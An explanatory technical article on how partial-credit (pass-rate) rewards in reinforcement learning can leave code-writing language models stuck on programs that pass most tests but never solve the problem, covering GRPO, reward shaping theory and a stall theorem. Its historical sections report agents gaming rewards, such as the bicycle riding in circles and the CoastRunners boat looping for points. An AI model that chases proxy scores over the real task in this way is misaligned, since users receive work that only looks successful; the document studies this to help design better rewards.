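# When Partial-Credit Rewards Leave Language Models Short of Full Solutions

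## Partial credit and outcome-only reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When a computer can check the result, as with code or a mathematics problem with a known answer, the simplest score is 1 for a fully correct result and 0 for anything else. This is called outcome-only or binary reward. Some developers instead give partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for a result that meets some of the requirements. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when full solutions are rare, but the model can also become very good at earning it without ever producing a full solution.

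On a programming problem with ten tests, a model in training might learn to write a simple program that passes eight tests every time. The other two tests use inputs too large for its slow method, so the program can't pass them unless the method changes. Or the model might try a faster algorithm, which sometimes passes all ten tests but often contains a bug and passes two. Someone who needs working software has little use for the simple program, however reliably the model writes it. Yet if each test is worth a tenth of a point, the simple program earns 0.8 on every attempt, while many attempts at the faster algorithm earn 0.2.

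Programs like the simple one occur in practice. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a task that asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One sampled program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before the enormous integers made it time out.

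The question is whether training on partial scores can keep a model producing the eight-test program instead of a full solution, and if so, why. A partial-credit plateau is a period of training when partial scores are high and steady but the rate of full solutions stays low.

### Policy, reward and gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. This distribution over outputs is the policy, and a rollout is one output sampled from it. A policy will usually produce both kinds of program from the example. It might write the simple program in 90 of 100 attempts and the ambitious one in the other 10, and training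 shifts these proportions.

The reward $r(x, y)$ is the score that the checker assigns to a rollout. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average over problems and over the rollouts that the policy produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that this average rises fastest:

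$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that the second factor is the parameter change that makes this rollout more likely, and that the reward weights that change. The algorithm needs only samples and their scores, so an output the model never samples cannot contribute to the estimate, however good it would have been.

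For a problem with $K$ tests, let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. Li and colleagues compare two rewards built from these results. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed, and the outcome-only reward is 1 only when that share is complete:

$$R_{\text{pass}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y), \qquad R_{\text{outcome}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_{\text{pass}}(x, y) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

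Under outcome-only reward, the program that passes only eight tests gets the same reward as one that crashes on its first line. Developers do train useful systems this way. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent built with the Agentica team, was trained on about 4,500 real software repair tasks. A patch received a reward of 1 if it passed every test in a selected set within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

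### Scoring a rollout against its group

Weighting rollouts by their raw reward gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. If every score for an easy problem lies between 0.8 and 1, raw weighting pushes up the probability of every rollout, even the worst. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each rollout's reward, which gives the rollout's advantage. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

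Much of the work on partial credit uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to avoid training a second large model just to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one rollout in a group of four is fully correct and the reward is outcome-only. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a closely related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), to language models. RLOO uses the average reward of the *other* rollouts as the baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation: $A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j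 \neq i} r_j$.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters for partial credit because it erases the size of the gap between rewards. If fifteen of sixteen rollouts pass two of ten tests and the other passes three, GRPO gives the better rollout an advantage of about 3.87. It would give the same advantage to a single perfect program among fifteen others that passed no tests. RLOO would assign 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Li and colleagues suspect this effect is why pass-rate reward sped up early training under GRPO, but much less so under RLOO.

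### When every rollout fails

Now suppose all four rollouts fail, two with the simple program (eight tests passed) and two with a buggy version of the ambitious one (two tests passed). Under outcome-only reward, all four scores are 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Some versions of GRPO also include a penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty can still change the parameters, but the problem's rewards contribute nothing to that update.

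With pass-rate reward, the same four rollouts score 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The gradient is nonzero again, which is the reason for using partial credit, but in this group it makes the simple program more likely and the ambitious one less likely.

Groups fail together more often on harder problems. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts get the same outcome-only score is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, all the rollouts in a group of sixteen get the same score about 85% of the time, almost always because they all failed. When $p$ is small, the chance of a useful group, meaning one with mixed scores, is roughly $Gp$, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a problem that the model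 solves a tenth as often gives a signal about a tenth as often.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups gave no gradient in a real run. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, using groups of four rollouts. Of 800 logged groups, 69% gave no gradient, and in 55% all four rollouts had failed. Across seven runs with this set-up, average accuracy rose only from 25.5% before training to 28.4%.

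Partial credit is one of several remedies, and the same experiments tested two others. Doubling the group size to eight raised accuracy to 81.7%. Keeping groups of four but scoring each rollout against a fixed reference (+1 for correct, −1 for wrong, regardless of the rest of the group) gave 73.8%. *DAPO* (2025) instead keeps sampling and discards every problem on which all rollouts succeed or all fail, until the batch contains only mixed groups. This keeps uniform groups, which provide no learning signal, out of the batch, but a problem the model never solves drops out of training altogether. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the first step. Its suggested fixes are an algorithm that rejects such groups or "a reward with a range", which would include partial credit.

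The case for partial credit is strongest when more sampling is very unlikely to produce a full solution. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave several models the artificial task of producing one particular film quotation, with reward only for the complete string. Qwen2-7B produced it on 3.5% of attempts before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B had a measured rate of 0.00% over 10,000 samples before training and remained at 0.00% afterwards, because it never produced the quotation during training and so never received a reward.

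For code, partial credit fills much of this gap. Li and colleagues examined the scores from a run with pass-rate reward, excluding groups whose rollouts all scored the same. In the remaining groups, 47% of rollouts had an intermediate score, and more than three quarters of the groups contained at least three different scores. The pass rate therefore distinguished between rollouts that a binary reward would have scored the same. A dense signal can still push training in the wrong direction.

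### Results, steps and measures of success

Partial credit here means credit for the final result. The checker runs the finished program and returns one number based on how many tests it passes. In GRPO's basic form, every token in the program receives the advantage computed from that number, so a correct loop and a bug three lines below it receive the same advantage. Other methods reward intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a process reward model grades each reasoning step, so that a token's advantage depends on the steps that follow it. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) instead rewards segments of an attempt for their progress towards a solution, even on problems that no attempt solves. Partial credit and step rewards both address the shortage of full successes, but each can fail in ways the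 other cannot.

Claims about a plateau also depend on the metric. The average partial score is the mean pass rate over all rollouts, which the training curve shows under pass-rate reward. The full-pass rate is the share of rollouts that pass every test. A policy that always writes the simple program has an average partial score of 0.8 and a full-pass rate of zero, so the reward curve can look healthy even if the model has never solved the problem.

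A further measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is fully correct. With $k = 1$ it equals the full-pass rate. Larger values of $k$ show whether the model can find a solution at all if it gets more tries. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ programs (at least $k$), count the $c$ that pass every test, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

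The fraction is the chance that a random choice of $k$ programs from the $n$ contains no correct one. If 2 of 16 programs are correct, the full-pass rate is 12.5% and the estimate of pass@4 is 45%. Substituting 12.5% for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^4$ gives 41%, and Li and colleagues point out that this shortcut is too low on average.

The two measures can differ widely in a trained system. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, DeepSWE solved 42.2% of tasks in a single attempt and 71.0% when Together AI counted a task as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeded. In the ten-test problem, a policy that still occasionally writes the ambitious program may have a poor full-pass rate but a respectable pass@16, whereas one that has stopped writing it has a pass@k of zero for every $k$. The second policy could easily have the higher average partial score.

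### Explanations for a plateau

Researchers disagree about why a model would reach the eight-test program and stay there. One explanation is that the learning dynamics trap it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, mediocre outputs can attract probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. A second explanation is that the reward has the wrong weights, so a model that never fully solves a problem can receive more reward on average than one that sometimes does. Li and colleagues fault the score itself, because the share of tests a program passes is an unreliable guide to how close it is to being correct. Others regard the plateau as a stage in training. In their view, partial credit brings full solutions within the model's reach and is then phased out in favour of outcome-only reward.

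## How shaped rewards misled earlier reinforcement learning agents

Researchers used partial rewards long before they trained language models with them. An untrained agent learning to ride a bicycle, cross a maze or play a video game could wander for a very long time before it reached a goal that gave any reward. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent there. Sometimes the agent instead found a behaviour that earned more than reaching the goal. In other cases, reaching the goal would still have earned the most, but the agent settled on a behaviour that earned less.

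### Collecting rewards in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

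Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle on a track with four positions, A, B, C and D, and a goal after D. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the last move, from D to the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right between positions. A move to the right now earns 2 points and a move to the left still loses 1, so going from B to C and back earns 1 point. Riding straight from B to the goal earns 104. An agent that makes the round trip between B and C 105 times earns 105, and it can keep adding points by continuing.

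The best-known later case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players. The score worked like the bicycle's bonus, because the agent could collect it repeatedly without getting any closer to the finish. This isn't quite a case of shaping, though, since OpenAI added nothing to the game's own score.

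In both cases the learning algorithm succeeded at increasing the reward it was given. OpenAI notes that the boat scored more by circling in the lagoon than it could by completing the course in the normal way, so a better algorithm would only have found a more efficient way to circle. Fixing the problem requires a different reward or another source of information about the task, such as human demonstrations.

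A local optimum is a different problem, in which the intended behaviour has the highest score but every small change to the agent's current behaviour lowers its score, so training stops short. One way to tell the two problems apart is to compare what the intended behaviour would earn under the training reward with what the agent earns now. If the intended behaviour would earn less, the reward is at fault, and if it would earn more, the agent has failed to find it or to learn it. On the ten-test programming problem, a correct program earns 1 and the simple program earns 0.8, so always writing the correct program would earn more than always writing the simple one. This rules out a loop like the bicycle agent's, but it doesn't show what happens to a policy that writes the correct program only occasionally.

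### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe from loops. In their setting, an agent acts many times in an episode. Each time, it takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, moves to a state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s, a, s')$. It tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of these rewards with each later one multiplied by a further factor of $\gamma$. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 late rewards count as much as early ones.

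The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. The shaping reward is then the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

By the theorem, adding $F$ to the reward does not change the set of optimal policies, whatever potential the designer picks. In Klassen's version of the track, the potentials of A, B, C and D are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. A move to the right still gains 3 points of shaping reward, but a move to the left now loses 3. Going from B to C and back therefore loses 2 points overall, the same as without shaping.

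The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. For a path of three steps from $s_0$ to $s_3$, the discounted shaping rewards are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the goal's potential on the track is 0, a bicycle that goes straight from B to the goal collects shaping rewards of +3, +3 and −9, which total −3. If it first goes back to A, it collects −3, +3, +3, +3 and −9, which also total −3. The detour therefore lowers the total reward by 2 points compared with going straight, just as it would without shaping.

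Ng and colleagues' result also covers random transitions and tasks that never end. The proof, as Klassen presents it, starts from the optimal action value $Q^*(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

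$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, from the value of every action in a state, and the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for the value of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

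Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe additive change even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead to new states.

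The classical guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys methods that change the shaping reward as the agent learns. According to the survey, how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning is unresolved.

### A partial score kept after failure

After the sum telescopes, the final term, $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ for an episode of $N$ steps, can cause trouble because the agent's actions affect where the episode ends. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does.

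Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a starting potential of 0, the shaped reward is 109 for the first ending and 900 for the second, so the agent should choose the one with no reward. To prevent this, Grześ requires the potential to be zero at whatever state ends the episode, even if the agent merely ran out of time there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. An earlier proposal, giving no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't help, because the states just before the two endings can also have different potentials.

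Partial credit for code breaks this condition. Suppose a coding agent edits a program over several turns, with the share of passing tests as the potential and no discounting. Its first edit raises the share from 0 to 0.5 and earns 0.5, its second raises the share to 0.8 and earns 0.3, and then time runs out. Under potential-based shaping, the agent loses 0.8 when the episode ends, so its total is zero. If it had solved the task, it would have lost the full 1 point of shaping and kept only the reward for success. A training set-up that lets the agent keep the 0.8 gives a failed ending a positive potential, as in Grześ's example.

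When a model writes one program and stops, the starting state is the problem and the final state is the finished program, whose potential must be zero. The shaping reward then reduces to $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the problem and is the same for every rollout. GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels this term. If every rollout fails, all the scores are still equal and there is still no gradient. A reward for finished programs that satisfies the theorem therefore cannot distinguish one failure from another, which is the purpose of partial credit.

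Partial credit doesn't always change which policy is best. The converse that Ng and colleagues proved shows only that the best policy can change in some environment, so a particular task may be unaffected. If the model can learn to write the correct program every time, doing so remains the best policy under pass-rate reward, since nothing else earns a full point. The ranking can change when the model can't succeed reliably. Suppose that when it attempts the ambitious program, it can at best pass all ten tests half the time and two tests otherwise. The average pass rate is then 0.6, less than the simple program's 0.8, although outcome-only reward would favour the ambitious program by 0.5 to 0.

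### A safe optimum that training never reaches

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the agent still has to learn it. The theorem allows any potential, but the choice greatly affects how easily the agent learns. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because learning would then be easy, but a designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent. In practice the designer estimates them. Ng and colleagues did this for a grid where each attempted move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, their potential rose with each flag, much like a milestone score. An estimate based on distance can steer the agent the wrong way if there is a wall between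 it and the goal.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied what happens then. Their reward is 1 if the agent ends within a small distance $\delta$ of the goal $g$, and otherwise minus the remaining distance:

$$\tilde r(s, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s, g) \le \delta \\ -d(s, g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent keeps this score when it fails, so the reward isn't potential-based. Like pass-rate reward, it gives the top score only for complete success and gives failures more the closer they come to it.

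Trott and colleagues' first example is a warped circular track. The agent has five steps to move along it, and to reach the goal it must first get farther from it in a straight line. When trained with the distance reward, the agent ends up near another point on the track that is close to the goal in a straight line. They call such a point a stable local optimum if training brings every policy in some surrounding region back to it. On this track they could see where the point was, so they added a reward for ending far from it. The agent then quickly learned to reach the goal.

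The second test was a maze of ten units by ten. The agent received its own coordinates and those of the goal, but no information about the walls, and it had 50 steps. Trott and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm, and added a bonus for randomness to keep it from settling on one strategy too early. With the distance reward, it learned to use a corridor along the top of the maze and didn't reach the goal in any of five runs. Methods designed for sparse rewards, which give a reward only at the goal, did little better. Hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the place they reached as the goal, succeeded in one run of five, as did a method that rewards the agent for curiosity. In a U-shaped maze for a simulated walking robot, the distance reward failed again because of the wall between the two arms of the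 U.

A third experiment is closer to writing code, because it has no wall and requires no detour. The agent moves around a grid of 13 by 13 pixels, all initially off, and can switch the pixel it stands on. It succeeds only if the finished picture matches a target exactly, and the distance is the number of wrong pixels. Every correct switch brings the picture closer to the target, so a skilled agent's score would rise all the way to success. An untrained agent, however, switches pixels more or less at random. If 30 of the 169 pixels should be on, its first switch corrects a pixel about 18% of the time and makes a correct one wrong about 82% of the time. Switching therefore lowers the score on average, and the agent learned to stop switching before it learned which pixels to switch, so it never made progress. In a similar task in the game Minecraft, where the agent had to build a given structure,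 it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

Whether an agent gets stuck in this way also depends on how it learns. The DQN algorithm, which forces the agent to keep trying random actions, gradually succeeded on the pixel task when it received a distance reward at every step. When it received only a single score at the end, it never learned the task either.

### Using one attempt to steer another

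The fix on the circular track required someone to know where the agent would get stuck. To do without this knowledge, Trott and colleagues developed Sibling Rivalry, which estimates the trap from the agent's own behaviour. It samples two rollouts from the same start with the same goal. The one that ends closer to the goal shows roughly where ordinary training would take the policy, so the method uses its final state as a place for the other to avoid. Each rollout in fact treats the other's final state, $\bar g$, as its "anti-goal". If it fails, its reward is

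$$r'(s, g, \bar g) = \min\big[0,\; -d(s, g) + d(s, \bar g)\big]$$

and if it reaches the goal, it still earns 1.

Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line and one rollout ends at −2. A sibling that also ends at −2 gets a reward of −2, the same as under the plain distance reward. A sibling that ends at +3 is further from the goal, but it is also 5 units from the first rollout. Its reward would be −3 + 5 = +2, but the formula caps it at 0, the most that a failure can earn. The plain distance reward would have given it −3 and pushed the policy back towards −2.

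The method also excludes the closer rollout from the update unless it reached the goal or ended within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of its sibling. This keeps training from reinforcing the near miss. The further rollout is always included. As the agent improves, sibling rollouts end at the goal more often. The anti-goal then coincides with the goal, so the two distances cancel, and a failed rollout receives a reward of about 0 while a successful one receives 1. The shaped reward therefore becomes the sparse reward without a schedule for phasing out the shaping.

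With Sibling Rivalry, PPO reached the goal in all five runs of the maze. It also learned the robot maze, the pixel task and the Minecraft task, where the distance reward alone had failed. The extra reward did not hurt performance in a plain corridor, where moving closer to the goal is always right.

The method still needs tuning, and it needs more when the distance measure fits the task poorly. In the maze, the agent explores widely but progresses slowly if $\epsilon$ is too small, and ends up in the same top corridor as before if it is too large. In the longest U-shaped mazes that Trott and colleagues tried, where almost every point has a worse score than the trap, success depended on choosing $\epsilon$ carefully. On the pixel task, including both siblings in every update worked best, so the changed reward was enough there.

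### From mazes to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model. Looping is the easiest failure to rule out, because a model that writes one program receives a single score of at most 1 and can't collect it repeatedly. An agent that acts over many turns and earns a reward at each milestone could still loop if it can undo a milestone and reach it again. But a model that receives only a single final score can still get stuck in a local optimum, as the maze and pixel agents did even though they received their reward only at the end of the episode.

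Language models that write code could plausibly have a similar problem to the pixel agent's. A model's early attempts at a faster algorithm contain bugs and pass few tests, much as the agent's early switches spoiled the picture, and training may suppress these attempts before the model learns to get them right. The big difference is that Trott and colleagues' agents began with no knowledge of their tasks, while a pretrained language model can already write working programs and may occasionally write the correct one.

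One such success can strongly affect training. If three simple programs in a group of four rollouts score 0.8 and one correct program scores 1, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the gap cancels out and the correct program gets the same advantage, +1.73, as it would under outcome-only reward. The maze agent trained on distance never had a successful rollout to learn from, whereas a language model might have one in every few groups. But if the ambitious attempt has a bug and scores 0.2, its advantage is −1.73 and training discourages it just as strongly. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee any successes. Clay and colleagues' Qwen3-8B never produced the film quotation.

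GRPO already samples several rollouts for each problem, which Sibling Rivalry could compare, but the method also requires measuring how far two failed attempts are from each other and how far each is from success. In a maze both are ordinary distances, whereas a program's pass rate measures only its distance from success. Comparing which tests two programs pass would roughly measure the distance between them, but it would treat a slow program and a fast one with a bug as identical whenever they fail the same tests.

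## The view that partial credit draws the policy away from full solutions

The maze and pixel agents began with almost no chance of success. Shang and colleagues prove that even a policy that starts with some chance of a full solution can become less likely to produce it while following the exact gradient of its average reward, because the probability of a more common partial solution grows faster. For example, a language model that writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts could do so less often after training, even though correct programs earn the highest reward.

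### How fast an output's logit grows

Suppose a policy chooses among a fixed list of complete outputs for one prompt. Each output $y$ has a logit $\theta_y$, a number that training can raise or lower, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}$$

Raising $\theta_y$ makes $y$ more likely and every other output less likely. The derivative of $\pi(y)$ is $\pi(y)(1 - \pi(y))$, and the derivative of any other output's probability $\pi(z)$ is $-\pi(z)\pi(y)$. The average reward is $V = \sum_z \pi(z) r(z)$, so its derivative with respect to one logit is

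$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\, r(y) - \pi(y) \sum_z \pi(z)\, r(z) = \pi(y)\big[r(y) - V\big] = \pi(y)\, A(y)$$

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this derivative, so an output's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the same rule for tasks with many steps, with an additional factor for how often the policy reaches each state.

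The probability factor is part of the exact gradient, so it is not a result of unlucky sampling. A small change to the logit of a one-in-a-thousand output barely changes the average reward, however good the output is, so the gradient for that logit is small.

A growing logit isn't enough to make an output more likely, because the other logits are moving too. The probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\Big[\pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2 A(z)\Big]$$

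The sum is the average growth rate of the logits, weighted by probability. An output whose logit grows more slowly than this average loses probability, even if it has the highest advantage.

### A common partial solution and a rare full one

Take a policy with one full solution, one partial solution and 799 bad outputs. The average reward at the start is −0.638, which gives these values:

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Growth rate of logit |
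|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 1 | 0.001 | 1.638 | 0.0016 |
| Partial solution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.438 | 0.2876 |
| Each bad output | −1 | 0.001 | −0.362 | −0.0004 |

The full solution has the larger advantage, but the partial solution's logit grows about 176 times as fast. The full solution's logit grows at a rate of 0.0016, far below the average of about 0.057, so its probability falls. After one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, the full solution's probability drops from 0.100% to 0.094%, while the partial solution's rises from 20% to 25%.

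Partial credit causes that fall. If the partial solution earned −1 like the bad outputs, the same step would raise the full solution's probability very slightly, from 0.1000% to 0.1002%.

The partial solution keeps gaining probability as long as bad outputs keep the mean reward below the partial solution's reward, because its advantage is then positive. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) describes this effect, in which worse outputs keep a dominant output's advantage positive, as self-trapping. With these rewards, the partial solution's advantage turns negative only when the full solution is more than nine times as likely as all the bad outputs together.

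Whether the full solution loses probability at first depends heavily on how rare it is. If the partial solution still started at 20% but the full solution started above about 3.6%, with the bad outputs sharing the rest, the full solution would gain probability from the first step, even if it were several times rarer than the partial one.

### What the theorem establishes

In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) had already found that training a softmax policy depends heavily on where it starts, an effect they named the "softmax gravity well". According to Shang and colleagues, that analysis showed that a policy is slow to leave a suboptimal output that it already gives high probability, but did not establish when or how strongly a policy comes to concentrate on such an output.

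Their Theorem 1 compares two training runs from the same starting policy. In one, the partial solution keeps its mediocre reward. In the other, it receives the lowest reward, like the bad outputs. Let $t_\star$ and $t_\star^{\text{no-med}}$ be the times at which the two runs first come within some small distance $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward, measured on the original scale and close enough that the partial solution alone can't satisfy it. For any length of time $T$, however large,

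$$t_\star - t_\star^{\text{no-med}} \ge T$$

provided that the full solution starts with a low enough probability.

In the proof's run with partial credit, the partial solution's logit grows much faster than the full solution's while the average reward is below the partial solution's reward. The full solution therefore loses probability until the policy is almost certain to produce the partial solution. The gradient is then tiny, because its size is at most a constant times the probability of all other outputs, so the policy takes a long time to move away. In the run without partial credit, the partial solution's advantage is negative throughout, and probability moves straight to the full solution.

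If the full solution starts with probability $\pi_0$, the proof gives a minimum time proportional to $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ with partial credit and a maximum time proportional to $\pi_0^{-1}$ without it. The exponents are close, so if the full solution becomes a million times rarer, the minimum grows by a factor of about 2.9 million and the maximum by a factor of a million. As $\pi_0$ shrinks, the guaranteed difference between the two times grows without limit, but their guaranteed ratio rises slowly. The real delay could be much longer, since the partial-credit figure is only a lower bound.

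At the start of training, rewards vary more between outputs with partial credit than without it, so the stall does not begin with rewards that barely differ, a known cause of slow training. The variation later disappears as the policy concentrates on the partial solution. A run can therefore stall in this way even if its scores vary substantially early on.

### The assumptions

The theorem applies to a simplified case, a linear softmax policy trained on one prompt by following the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. In this policy, each output $y$ has a fixed list of numbers, called its feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle \phi(y), \theta \rangle$ of that vector with the parameters $\theta$. The theorem also requires the feature vectors to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and the inner product of any two is zero. Reinforcing one output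 then does not change any other logit, as in the example with 801 separate logits.

Shang and colleagues give a less obvious condition on the starting policy in an appendix. The bad outputs may have only a small share of the probability, between 4% and 8% if the partial solution earns 0.8, and the full solution must be rare. Together these conditions put at least 80% of the starting probability on the partial solution. The example above, where the partial solution starts at 20%, shows the mechanism but falls outside the theorem. So the proof covers a policy that already produces the partial solution most of the time and becomes nearly certain to produce it. It doesn't explain how a policy comes to favor the partial solution in the first place.

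In simulations, Shang and colleagues started a five-output policy at 50% on the partial solution and 5%, 10% or 15% on the full one, with the same rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The policy first concentrated on the partial solution and stagnated, and this lasted longer when the full solution started out less likely. When the partial solution earned −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the full solution. The results were similar when training used one sampled output at a time rather than the exact gradient.

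By the same analysis, some partial credit should do little harm. An output that earns less than the policy's current average has a negative advantage, so it generally loses probability. For example, if the policy already averages five tests out of ten, credit for passing two won't make it favor outputs that pass only two. An output's reward also matters little over a limited stretch of training if the policy almost never produces that output. Partial credit is dangerous when it goes to a partial solution that scores above the current average and is much more common than the full solution.

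Some evidence suggests that the rule about averages carries over to real language models. Shang and colleagues trained four of them with each of 13 reward models, which score outputs on tasks without an automatic check. Reward models are often judged by how often they rank a better output above a worse one. Shang and colleagues changed this measure so that a wrong ranking did not count against the reward model when the worse outputs still scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually correlated better with how much the language model improved, though the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to likely outputs did not consistently help, so this test offers less support for the rule about rare outputs.

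### Partial solutions that resemble the full one

In a real language model, outputs share parameters, and reinforcing one program changes the probability of others. For a linear softmax policy, this adds a second term to the growth rule:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle \phi(y), \theta \rangle = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

If the partial and full solutions have a positive inner product, reinforcing the partial one also raises the logit of the full one, at least while the partial solution's advantage is positive. If the inner product is negative, reinforcing the partial solution lowers that logit instead.

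Shang and colleagues prove that a negative inner product lengthens the minimum delay. For some starting policies, the average reward never exceeds the partial solution's reward, however long training lasts, even though some parameter setting would make the full solution almost certain. This is a stronger result than the long delay in Theorem 1.

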